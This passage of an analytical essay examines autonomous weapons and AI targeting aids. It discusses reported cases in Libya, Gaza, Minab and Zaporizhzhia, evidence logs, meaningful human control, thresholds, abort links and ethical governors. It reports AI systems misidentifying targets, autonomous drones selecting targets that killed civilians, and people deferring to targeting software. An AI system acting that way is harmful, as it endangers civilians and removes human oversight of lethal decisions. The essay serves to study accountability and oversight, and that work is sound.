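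Critics say that none of this justifies letting a weapon attack people unless a human vetoes it. The ICRC, for example, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Unlike a rocket, a person may be a civilian or may surrender. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and whether they are wounded, and a weapon can't reliably determine either from heat and shape.

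Another difference is that an incoming missile forces the crew to act within seconds, while our commander could usually wait for a clearer picture and risk only losing a target. This seems to be the stronger objection, and it also applies when an army runs defensive weapons automatically against attacks too light to require automation, as the US Army did with the Patriot in 2003.

Some attacks on people are also urgent. Troops about to be overrun have almost as little time as a missile-defence crew, but they still have to tell fighters from civilians. Defence against small drones is another hard case, because the drones leave little time to react but civilians fly them too. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them.

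### Whether automation frees time for hard cases

Supporters of automation reply that it can give people more time to think. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven at its start, said in March 2026 that his analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it before they had such tools.

Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes of work, divided in those proportions, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven. The team can use the 90 minutes saved per target to examine doubtful cases, or it can process ten times as many targets and still give each one three minutes of analysis.

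The tenfold increase in strikes that CSIS describes suggests that the United States has used much of the saving to attack more targets. Feldstein told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. But faster processing doesn't have to lead to more strikes. The Washington Institute reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

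Freeing time for hard cases also works only if the software can identify them. Suppose it handles eight of every ten proposals itself and passes two to a person. At ten proposals a minute, the reviewer is now busy 67% of the time, which is manageable. But 480 attacks an hour go ahead without review, and if 1% of those are mistakes, that is nearly five an hour. The software would class a covered lorry that closely matches the profile of a troop carrier as an easy case, so no person would review it.

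Checking targets against different evidence could catch some of these errors. NDTV reports that targeting experts have suggested using software to compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This might reveal that a building is a school, but it wouldn't help identify a truck.

There isn't good evidence that armies have used the saved time to reduce civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed too.

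Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. For supervision, that would mean recording how long people spent on each target and finding out what the strike hit.

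## Why it is hard to establish afterwards who decided

Investigators at the scene of a strike can often work out what it hit. It is harder to find out who or what chose the target, because most of the evidence is inside the weapon or belongs to the army that fired it.

Suppose an inspector reaches a burnt truck the morning after a strike and finds fragments of the munition. If that model can fly both under remote control and by itself, the fragments will look much the same whether a pilot picked out the truck on a screen or nobody did. The explosion probably destroyed the memory chip that could show which happened. The army still has the order, the settings and perhaps some video, but it will usually keep them secret.

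Witnesses may not settle who decided either, because everyone involved has a reason to slant their account. A manufacturer may advertise autonomy to buyers and play it down after a death. An army may insist that a human decided, to show that it followed its own policy, or it may blame the software to protect an officer. The side under attack may stress autonomy because a killer robot attracts more attention than an ordinary drone. As late as November 2026, Anews wrote that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

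| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon fragments | The type of weapon, and often whose it was | Who or what chose the target |
| No antenna and no radio signal | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the weapon chose a target or flew to fixed coordinates |
| Software recovered from a wreck | What the weapon could recognise and attack | Whether that function was switched on |
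| A maker's brochure | What the maker says the weapon can do | What it did on the day |
| Anonymous insiders | How people made the decision, as some of them saw it | Whether their experience was typical |

Outsiders may not even know which procedure an army was supposed to follow. The Pentagon used to publish its targeting doctrine online, sometimes after freedom of information requests, but NDTV reports that only an outdated 2018 edition is now public.

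Two of four much-discussed cases, in Libya and Ukraine, involve drones that may have chosen their own targets. The other two, in Gaza and Iran, involve decision-support systems, and people dispute how much the users of those systems really decided.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition. In 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove the warlord Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

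Commentators then debated whether a robot had killed a person without human supervision for the first time, which the panel had not claimed. The panel's "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked the convoys, and a munition that can attack without a data link may still have had one. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed out that the panel also did not specify whether anyone died in an autonomous attack.

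The panel's sources are also hard to check. One footnote covers the whole passage on the fighting. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but does not link any of them to the claim about autonomy. Turkey did not give the panel detailed answers about its arms transfers. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the findings on the drone are a small part of a 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment on it.

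After the report came out, STM denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But The Independent cites STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning to "select and engage" targets. Both statements could be true if the software proposes a target and the drone, as sold, requires an operator to confirm it. The Lieber Institute's article describes the drone as able to operate autonomously or manually. It remains unknown whether any Kargu-2 in Libya attacked in autonomous mode, who chose the mode, and whether anyone died as a result.

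In that article, the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu thinks the question that matters is whether the drones could comply with the law, for instance by sparing retreating soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, rather than whether a robot had killed for the first time. That is the right question about the weapon, but to assign blame, an investigator also needs to know which mode the drone was in. If it killed a man with his hands up, a pilot who saw him on a screen may have committed a crime. If no pilot was watching, investigators have to examine who launched the drone and what they knew about its software.

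### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that searches data on suspected combatants and helps recommend targets. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

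Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of approvals within seconds were likely incorrect. Citing a 2024 *Washington Post* article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

If that is right, responsibility lies mainly with more senior people. A commander who accepts lower confidence decides, in effect, that the army will attack more people who are not militants. An officer who then approves a name quickly may be following the commander's policy.

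The accounts are compatible because they concern different steps. Commanders could have set the confidence level while some officers spent only seconds on the names that passed it. Other analysts might have already spent hours on those names, or those seconds might have been the only human check. Testimony from six officers can't establish what was typical, and a general rule that analysts must examine every target doesn't show that they did.

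Lavender is not an autonomous weapon on any of these accounts, because people approved the strikes. How much those people decided is still unknown. The army could clear up much of this by publishing records showing what each analyst opened and when, and what confidence level applied that week, but it does not seem to have done so.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives an account based on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of failures:

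1. American intelligence had listed the site years earlier as a military compound. By 2017 walls seem to have separated the school from the neighbouring naval base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
3. The site went into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
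4. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
5. Nobody from the command's civilian harm team reviewed the site. The team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve it.

On this account, the original mistake was human. People had classified the site as military, and nobody corrected the entry. Maven is decision-support software, and the site went through several stages of review before the launch. The officials blame excessive reliance on AI for the failure to catch the error. It is still unclear how much Maven contributed to the site's place on the first day's list, what each reviewer saw, and whether the civilian harm team would have noticed the school.

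Palantir, which makes Maven, told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. This fits the officials' account. But the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies, so the kind of check staff wrongly assumed they had was apparently feasible.

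In Minab the main obstacle to proof is secrecy, since much of the evidence evidently survives. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials. A few days later, Stewart and Ali could report only that investigators thought U.S. responsibility was likely, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to find the truth and share it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In July, President Trump said, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there."

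The military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN report carried by The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In September UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". By then the Pentagon's own inquiry had been almost complete for months. In October Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold its report at least until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The report was still unpublished in late November.

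Even the timing of the missiles is uncertain. Fox News carried a report of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert told Stewart and Ali that the images suggested near-simultaneous strikes on the school and the base. A 40-minute gap might have given someone time to stop the second missile.

### Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that once close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

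Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the experts' evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six flying together transmitted a radio signal. They carried Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain and the code that indicated what kinds of object the drone would attack.

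The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that merely flew to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either and might use a minicomputer and terrain images to navigate. But only the Ukrainian side has described the code. Reporters photographed the modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but neither the photographs nor the confirmation shows what software was running. Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the published accounts leave some doubt about whether the readable module came from that drone.

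Even if the Ukrainian findings are correct, it is doubtful that a machine decided to kill these people. The drone never reached its target because, according to The Insider, it failed to get around a nearby building. The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a navigation error, which a human pilot could also have made. People had already chosen to send explosives to a gas station in a city. The attack might not even count as autonomous under the American directive, because the tanks at one chosen station could be a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. A drone that could search for propane tanks anywhere in the city would clearly qualify as autonomous.

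It is also unknown why Russia chose such targets. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the targets in the tests were fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. If the order named the gas station, saying that software picked the tank does little to excuse the people who gave the order.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. The government has not confirmed the claim and officially says it fields no such weapons. Kokhanovskyy may gain customers from the story,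 and the government has reason to stay silent because it is taking part in UN talks on these weapons.

### Whether machines leave better records

The best counterargument is that a machine can leave a fuller record than a soldier's memory. Frightened people misremember, and they may protect themselves or their friends. Without the recordings from the *Vincennes*, investigators might have accepted the crew's sincere but false memory of a diving fighter. Ukrainian experts got information from the module in Zaporizhzhia that a captured drone operator might have withheld.

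But a machine keeps only the records it was designed to keep. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. The recorders on the *Vincennes* returned with the ship, but a loitering munition destroys any data it has not already transmitted, and if its link is jammed, it cannot send a last picture.

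Even a detailed record can omit important facts. An entry such as "approved, 13:19:58" doesn't show whether the officer looked at the image. Autonomous weapons could still make investigations easier than they are now, provided that armies build in recording and let people outside the military see the records.

### What a useful log contains

A log has to answer the three questions that make a strike ethically ambiguous. For the truck, in the version with a supervisor, it might look like this:

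| Question | What the log must record | What it might show about the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The order and who gave it; the weapon's mode throughout and who changed it; whether the attack needed approval or went ahead without a veto | The commander ordered an attack on armoured vehicles at noon. At 1.20 pm the munition chose the truck, and the supervisor could only veto |
| What did they know, and what could they control? | The images, labels and warnings on each screen and how long they were there; the test results each person had received; the age of the intelligence; whether an abort command would have arrived in time | The supervisor had a blurred image for six seconds and a working link. The commander's summary left out that the tests took place in a desert |
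| Was it a wrong or an accident? | The software version, threshold, sensor data and match score; the error rate that officials had accepted, and for what terrain; what the munition actually hit | The truck scored just above the threshold. The software worked as designed, on terrain where nobody had tested it |

The records needed to establish who decided vary from case to case. In Libya, investigators could answer most of the open questions if they knew the weapon's mode and who set it. For Lavender, they need the confidence level and the time each analyst spent on a file. For Minab, the log would have to start before planners opened the target file, because the crucial warning dated from 2019 and was in another system. It would also have to show where each piece of intelligence came from, when someone last checked it, and which databases nobody searched.

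The army also has to keep logs of attacks that went well and of those that supervisors aborted. If it keeps them only when someone complains, nobody can calculate how often the weapon makes mistakes.

Because the munition destroys itself, the launch station should keep a record of the order, the settings and the software version, and the munition should transmit its last image and target score before it dives. If jamming blocks that transmission, investigators could still establish who launched the munition and with what limits, but they might never learn why it selected a particular truck.

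### Who has to be able to read it

A log that only the attacking unit can open is of little use to anyone who doubts the unit's account. The investigator needs to be independent of the commander, but that isn't enough. To investigate Minab, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command, according to Fox News, but the Pentagon still controls when anyone else will see the findings. At least one body that does not answer to the armed forces, such as a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance, would need access to the original records.

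The inquiry's experts would also need the version of the software used in the strike, to run the stored sensor data through it again and see whether it still classified the truck as armour. If only the manufacturer can decode the log, the inquiry depends on a company that may be at fault. To make later changes detectable, the army could lodge a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body on the day of the strike. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but it no longer matches if someone edits the file.

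Armies have a legitimate reason to object to readable logs, since an enemy who recovers one could learn how the weapon identifies targets and disguise its vehicles. That justifies encrypting the copy inside the weapon, but not withholding the other copy from a cleared investigator or refusing the driver's family a plain account of who launched the munition, what those people knew and why the software classified the truck as a target. Whether states have a legal duty to keep and disclose such records is a separate question.

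Even a complete log would not record whether a commander secretly hoped to hit refugees. If the log showed that officials had accepted one wrong attack in a hundred on roads that civilians use, someone would still have to judge whether they were entitled to do so.

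## Whether design can restore control and responsibility

A log helps only after a strike, but an army can also try to design the munition and the procedures for using it so that somebody is in control beforehand. Engineers can make the software harder to trigger, commanders can shrink the search area, and designers can change what the supervisor sees. The usual standard for judging whether these measures are enough is *meaningful human control*.

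### Where the standard came from

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without a human's authorisation. It thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed the attack. Two years later a minister told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied in April 2013 that the government had to explain what it counted as control, and proposed three requirements for "meaningful human control over individual attacks":

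- Information. Operators and planners know the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why any specific object has come up as a target.
- Action. A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Our commander performed a positive act when she launched the munition, and her army can make her answer for it. But she had no information about why the software would pick this particular truck. She could reply that the whole two-hour search was one attack and that she knew a good deal about it. The group Article 36 accepts that a single attack can include several targets, but not that it can include several attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings. A search over 100 square kilometres of roads and villages looks like several attacks.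 The group also wrote that someone always sets some limits on a mission, and that this alone is not enough.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that "meaningful human control" includes "meaningful" because a person can be present without being effective. Diplomats now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more precise.

### Tracking and tracing

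In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained that neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what meaningful human control required. They took one from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. For example, a phobia that keeps someone indoors while a stranger needs help in the street doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

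*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts were different, the system would have to respond differently. For example, it would detect any children at the target and change its behaviour, and it would not report children who were not there.

*Tracing* requires at least one person, somewhere between design and use, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

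The commander wanted to destroy armour and spare everyone else, but the munition treated a truck as it would have treated a troop carrier, so it failed to track her reasons on that occasion. One failure doesn't rule out tracking in general, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only reasonable reliability and don't specify how much. But they also care about which features the system responds to. In their example, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow. Shaya's radar network had the same fault, since it could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. A munition with such a classifier might pass every test on the range and still fail to track anything the commander cares about.

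*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on civilian AI agents, adds that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the more distant ones. A munition that destroys a troop carrier parked beside a clinic does exactly what the order described, but if the army was fighting to protect the people of that district, the strike defeats the order's purpose.

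Tracing can fail even if everyone is honest and somebody knows the weapon's limits. Suppose the testers know that nobody has tried the munition over farmland, but regard its use as the commander's responsibility. The commander knows that she will answer for the launch, but overestimates the munition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a very similar case and conclude that nobody has meaningful control, because no single person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The remedy is for one person to understand both. Users have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

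A weapon can be under human control and still be used wrongly. A commander who sends the munition after refugees, knowing that it will misidentify their lorries as troop carriers, meets both conditions for control and is guilty because she has that control.

### Control fixed before launch

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*) that a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, because control depends on whether people set the rules the weapon follows, not on whether they take part when it fires.

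People can limit what an autonomous weapon does in many ways. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and a drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can also choose the place, time and target profile to allow for the weapon's weaknesses. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites and uses it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are active and farmers are asleep.

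Wood thinks tracking is too demanding a condition for control. A thermostat set to 72°F can't detect that a sick colleague who needs a warmer room is coming. If its owner forgets to turn it up, the owner has failed in a duty, but the thermostat was still under control. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air likewise controls the rifle, though not where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. Wood also argues that requiring control over each individual attack is effectively a ban, and would rule out missile defences that few people object to.

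This makes control fairly easy to have, as Himmelreich's account did, so showing that someone has control settles less than it seems to. A commander could control the munition and still be grossly negligent. Wood accepts this and says the argument is not a case for such weapons.

The thermostat is also a convenient example, because its owner knows what it will do at every temperature. Wood says control requires competence, which means users must be able to reasonably foresee the weapon's effects. By that test, our commander did not have meaningful control of the weapon over farmland, because her one-page summary gave results from a desert. Yet Wood also writes that people who use unpredictable systems still control them, and treats the unpredictability as a problem for the law on distinguishing civilians from soldiers. The two claims can't both be right for a learned classifier that nobody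 has tested on the terrain. The competence condition seems better to keep, since without it nearly any launch would count as controlled.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already granted that control need not be close to the attack in space or time, but they had doubts about relying on commanders. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to weigh before each launch, including how the weapon compares with a human-operated one, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could take it over and how well its operators are trained. They don't think an army can assume that a busy general will manage this just because procedure requires it.

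Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to do that work in advance. Before a deployment, the commander sits down with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts and runs the weapon through many scenarios. They slow down systems that act too fast for people to follow, and speed up those that spend weeks doing almost nothing. The result is an *advance control directive*, which the commander signs. It would list, among other things:

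- the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities;
- the terrain and weather that it is fit for;
- the missions that the directive authorises, and their limits;
- the commander's goals and how much risk she accepts;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does; and
- what the weapon must record.

The terrain entry for our munition would have said "desert", and somebody would have had to notice. That alone makes the idea attractive. Devitt also holds that a commander who signs with partial information isn't choosing freely enough to be morally responsible, so the directive would protect her as well as bind her.

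Devitt models her proposal on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. She reports extensive evidence that these documents don't lead to the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to anticipate them. She responds that designers can restrict a weapon to a few functions, and that a weapon won't change its mind as a patient might. But a munition, unlike a doctor, can't recognize when its instructions no longer fit the circumstances. Patients also accept risks to themselves, whereas the people a weapon might harm haven't agreed to any. Devitt reports no trial of her method, and recommends it only for weapons whose use is already justified.

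In their chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control" because they think it assumes micromanagement. They prefer mission command, in which a leader states the intent and the limits and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. This suits a sergeant, who can consider what the colonel was trying to achieve when the plan no longer fits. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. A munition that compares shapes with a profile does not understand intent, so a commander would be wrong to trust it as she would a sergeant.

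### Whether the people stay fit to control

All these proposals assume that a commander or supervisor can think the matter through. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that we cannot take this for granted. She too starts from Fischer and Ravizza but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. To be responsible, people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough, and own the process by which they decide, and she argues that weapons with AI weaken all three conditions.

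People working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubt and missing evidence. They also can't see what the software's output is based on. An operator who receives a dubious order from an officer may know that officer's training and prejudices, and can object. She has no comparable knowledge of a classifier, and frequent software updates may undo whatever sense she has developed of how it behaves. A system that keeps proposing targets also creates a sense of urgency, which pushes people to act rather than deliberate. Schwarz fears that armed forces could lose the habit of moral judgment over the years.

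Parts of her account go beyond the evidence. She writes that the mismatch between people and AI invariably favours the machine's decision, but the Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's study trusted a targeting system less than they trusted human officers. She also predicts a loss of moral skill, which nobody seems to have tested in soldiers. Other findings fit her account. For example, Faas and colleagues measured a weaker sense of responsibility in people whom software had left with one option.

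Schwarz's argument is mainly about systems that keep a person in the chain, and Wood largely agrees with her about these. He calls decision-support systems "will-offloading", because an officer who defers to a recommendation has stopped deciding, even though a human approves every strike. He thinks an autonomous weapon can be better, since its user has to think about the whole attack before launch, at a desk and without a countdown. This is a real advantage if it happens, but the staff who draw the search area and choose the threshold increasingly use decision-support software too, and a commander on her fortieth launch may accept yesterday's settings as readily as a tired supervisor accepts a label. Schwarz's worries therefore still apply to control before launch, though with less force because the decisions are made in calmer conditions.

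### Smaller areas, stricter thresholds

Limits on area, time and target type deal with out-of-date information and the scarcity of targets. A stricter threshold deals with misidentification.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 objects were targets, and the munition accepted 95% of targets and 1% of everything else. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers those rates to 80% and 0.2%. Suppose also that intelligence indicates most of the armour is in one tenth of the area, which holds 100 objects, 12 of them targets. These figures are again illustrative, and the army again sends enough munitions to attack everything the software accepts.

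| Settings | Targets attacked | Targets missed, out of 20 | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original area and threshold | 19 | 1 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Stricter threshold only | 16 | 4 | 2.0 | 11% |
| Smaller area only | 11.4 | 8.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Both | 9.6 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Smaller area only, but the intelligence was wrong and it holds 2 targets | 1.9 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 34% |

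With both limits, wrong attacks fall from about ten to one in every five such missions. But the army also destroys only half as many tanks, and those it misses may go on to kill its soldiers or shell a town. The calculation can't settle whether this tradeoff is justified, but it allows an identifiable person to make that choice before anyone has died.

Shrinking the area always reduces the number of civilian vehicles at risk, but it makes each attack more likely to hit a target only if targets make up a larger share of the objects inside. In the last row, that share stays the same, so a commander who draws a small box around an ordinary stretch of road still has a one-in-three chance of hitting the wrong object with her first munition.

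A shorter time limit helps similarly. If our commander had set a limit of 20 minutes at noon instead of two hours, the munition would have been inactive for an hour by the time the truck came by at 1.20 pm. But she would have gained nothing if she had then launched one munition after another until two o'clock without checking the roads again. Narrowing the target type from "armoured vehicles" to "tanks" helps because few civilian vehicles have a turret and a long gun. It also spares ambulances built on a troop carrier's hull, but the munition would no longer attack the troop carriers either.

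Thresholds fail when the software gives a wrong identification a high confidence score. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident of seeing an enemy truck. That number measures how well the image fits the model, not how often such an object is a truck. Cardboard wheels made to fool the sensor, or other vehicles seen through fog, can therefore get the same score. Suppose five lorries under tarpaulins join the traffic and score just as real armour does. Even with the stricter threshold over the whole area, the munitions would attack four of them, and the share of wrong attacks would rise from 11% to 27%. Raising the threshold further would spare tanks and lorries at the same rate. Only a better classifier, or avoiding roads that such lorries use, would help.

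Wood suggests requiring several sensors to agree. If two sensors each mistook 1% of other objects for targets, and their errors were independent, together they would accept one in 10,000. But the errors often have a common cause. A bulldozer is metal, loud and heavy, so it passes the radar, the microphone and the vibration sensor. Wood also notes that tanks on soft ground cause little vibration, so a commander might sensibly switch that sensor off. This removes a check, and the one-page summary may give error rates for a munition with every sensor on.

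### Links that can be cut

An abort link lets a supervisor stop a mistaken strike after launch, but only if the munition waits long enough for him to act. The supervisor in the earlier example needed 12 seconds to understand the picture and abort, but the munition hit the truck in six. He would have had time if the munition had been required to circle for 15 seconds after choosing a target, sending him pictures as it did. If the target really is a tank, the delay also gives its crew time to reach cover or shoot the munition down.

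The harder design question is what the munition should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it attacks anyway, the operator cannot veto the strike in heavy fighting, when a mistake is likely and nobody is watching. If it breaks off, the enemy can protect a tank with a cheap jammer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, names the fear of jamming as one reason armed forces develop weapons that keep fighting when cut off from human control. The drones over Zaporizhzhia are an extreme case, since they reportedly carried no antennas and so would have had no link to jam.

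An abort link is therefore most reliable where the army least needs autonomy. A compromise would let the munition continue an attack after losing contact only inside a small area that someone has recently checked for civilians, and make it break off everywhere else. The army would lose some targets to jamming, but its supervisors would no longer take the blame for attacks they could not stop.

### Judging before seeing the answer

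Automation bias depends on the supervisor seeing the machine's answer, so a designer can hide that answer until the supervisor has made a judgment. The screen shows the object without a label, and the label appears only after the supervisor enters "military", "civilian" or "can't tell". Wood warns that a recommendation that comes first colours all the thinking that follows.

Even a mediocre supervisor could greatly reduce the share of wrong attacks. Suppose he judges 80% of objects correctly, his errors are independent of the software's, and the munition attacks only if both classify the object as military. With the original area and threshold, it would attack about 15 targets and two other objects, so 11% of the attacks would be wrong, about the same as with the stricter threshold. The software would pass him only about 29 objects, which he could review in less than ten minutes at 20 seconds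 each. The benefit depends almost entirely on his independence, because if he sees the software's label first and simply goes along with it, the share of wrong attacks returns to 34%.

Experiments with soldiers have not yet properly tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing the system's advice. In the aircraft test that Kahn and colleagues gave to West Point cadets, no group saw the advice before judging, so the test could not show whether judging first helped. However, they cite research finding that the best designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it themselves.

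Since some cadets still switched to a wrong answer, one refinement would be to lock the supervisor's first answer and stop the attack if it disagrees with the software's label, even if the supervisor changes his mind after seeing the label. The method fails if the picture is too poor to judge, or if something such as a tarpaulin over a square load misleads both the supervisor and the software. It also needs time and a working communications link. A munition that waits for a human's matching judgment is no longer an autonomous weapon, so the army would be giving up autonomy for that attack rather than supervising it better.

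### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let the supervisor see why the software classified something as a target. The software might highlight the parts of an image that most influenced its classification, or list the features that matched the target profile. If it classified a truck as a target but highlighted the field behind it, the supervisor would have good reason to abort.

Explanations can also make oversight worse. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A message such as "tracked chassis, 94%" looks like a reason but only restates the classification and adds a number. A supervisor with six seconds to decide would also have to read it instead of looking at the picture.

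Explanations of what a classifier relies on are more useful during development, months before the weapon is used. A developer who sees that a network identifies wolves by the snow around them can collect new pictures and retrain it, with no deadline and nobody in danger. The same check on a munition's classifier might show that it relies on the look of desert ground. Testers could then report that specific weakness instead of noting only that they had not tried farmland.

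### Software that refuses, and a signature

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed two further components. One, the *ethical governor*, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It holds constraints that people have drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. By default it blocks the attack, allowing it only if the orders require it and no constraint forbids it. If it allows the attack, it then looks for the way to carry it out that would do the least harm to civilians.

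Such a component can prevent attacks on correctly identified objects in the wrong place. At Kunduz, the gunship crew had taken off without the list of protected sites that included the hospital. A governor with that list and data on the aircraft's position and aim could have blocked the attack. But a governor can only check attacks against the data it gets from sensors and databases. It would not have prevented the strike at Minab, because the database listed the school as a military site. It would not have saved the truck driver either, because the classifier would have reported an armoured vehicle, the orders called for attacks on armoured vehicles, and no constraint forbade an attack there.

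Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still. Article 36 objected in 2013 to treating this as a problem for software to solve, because nobody can state how much civilian harm is too much and each case needs a moral judgment. A programmer could enter the number of civilian deaths that destroying a tank would justify, but the governor would then apply that person's judgment, perhaps years later and in a place the programmer never considered.

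Before a mission, Arkin's *responsibility advisor* shows the operator and the commander what they will be responsible for and any changes made to the constraints, and requires them to accept responsibility explicitly. Anyone who overrides a refusal by the governor must accept responsibility for that too.

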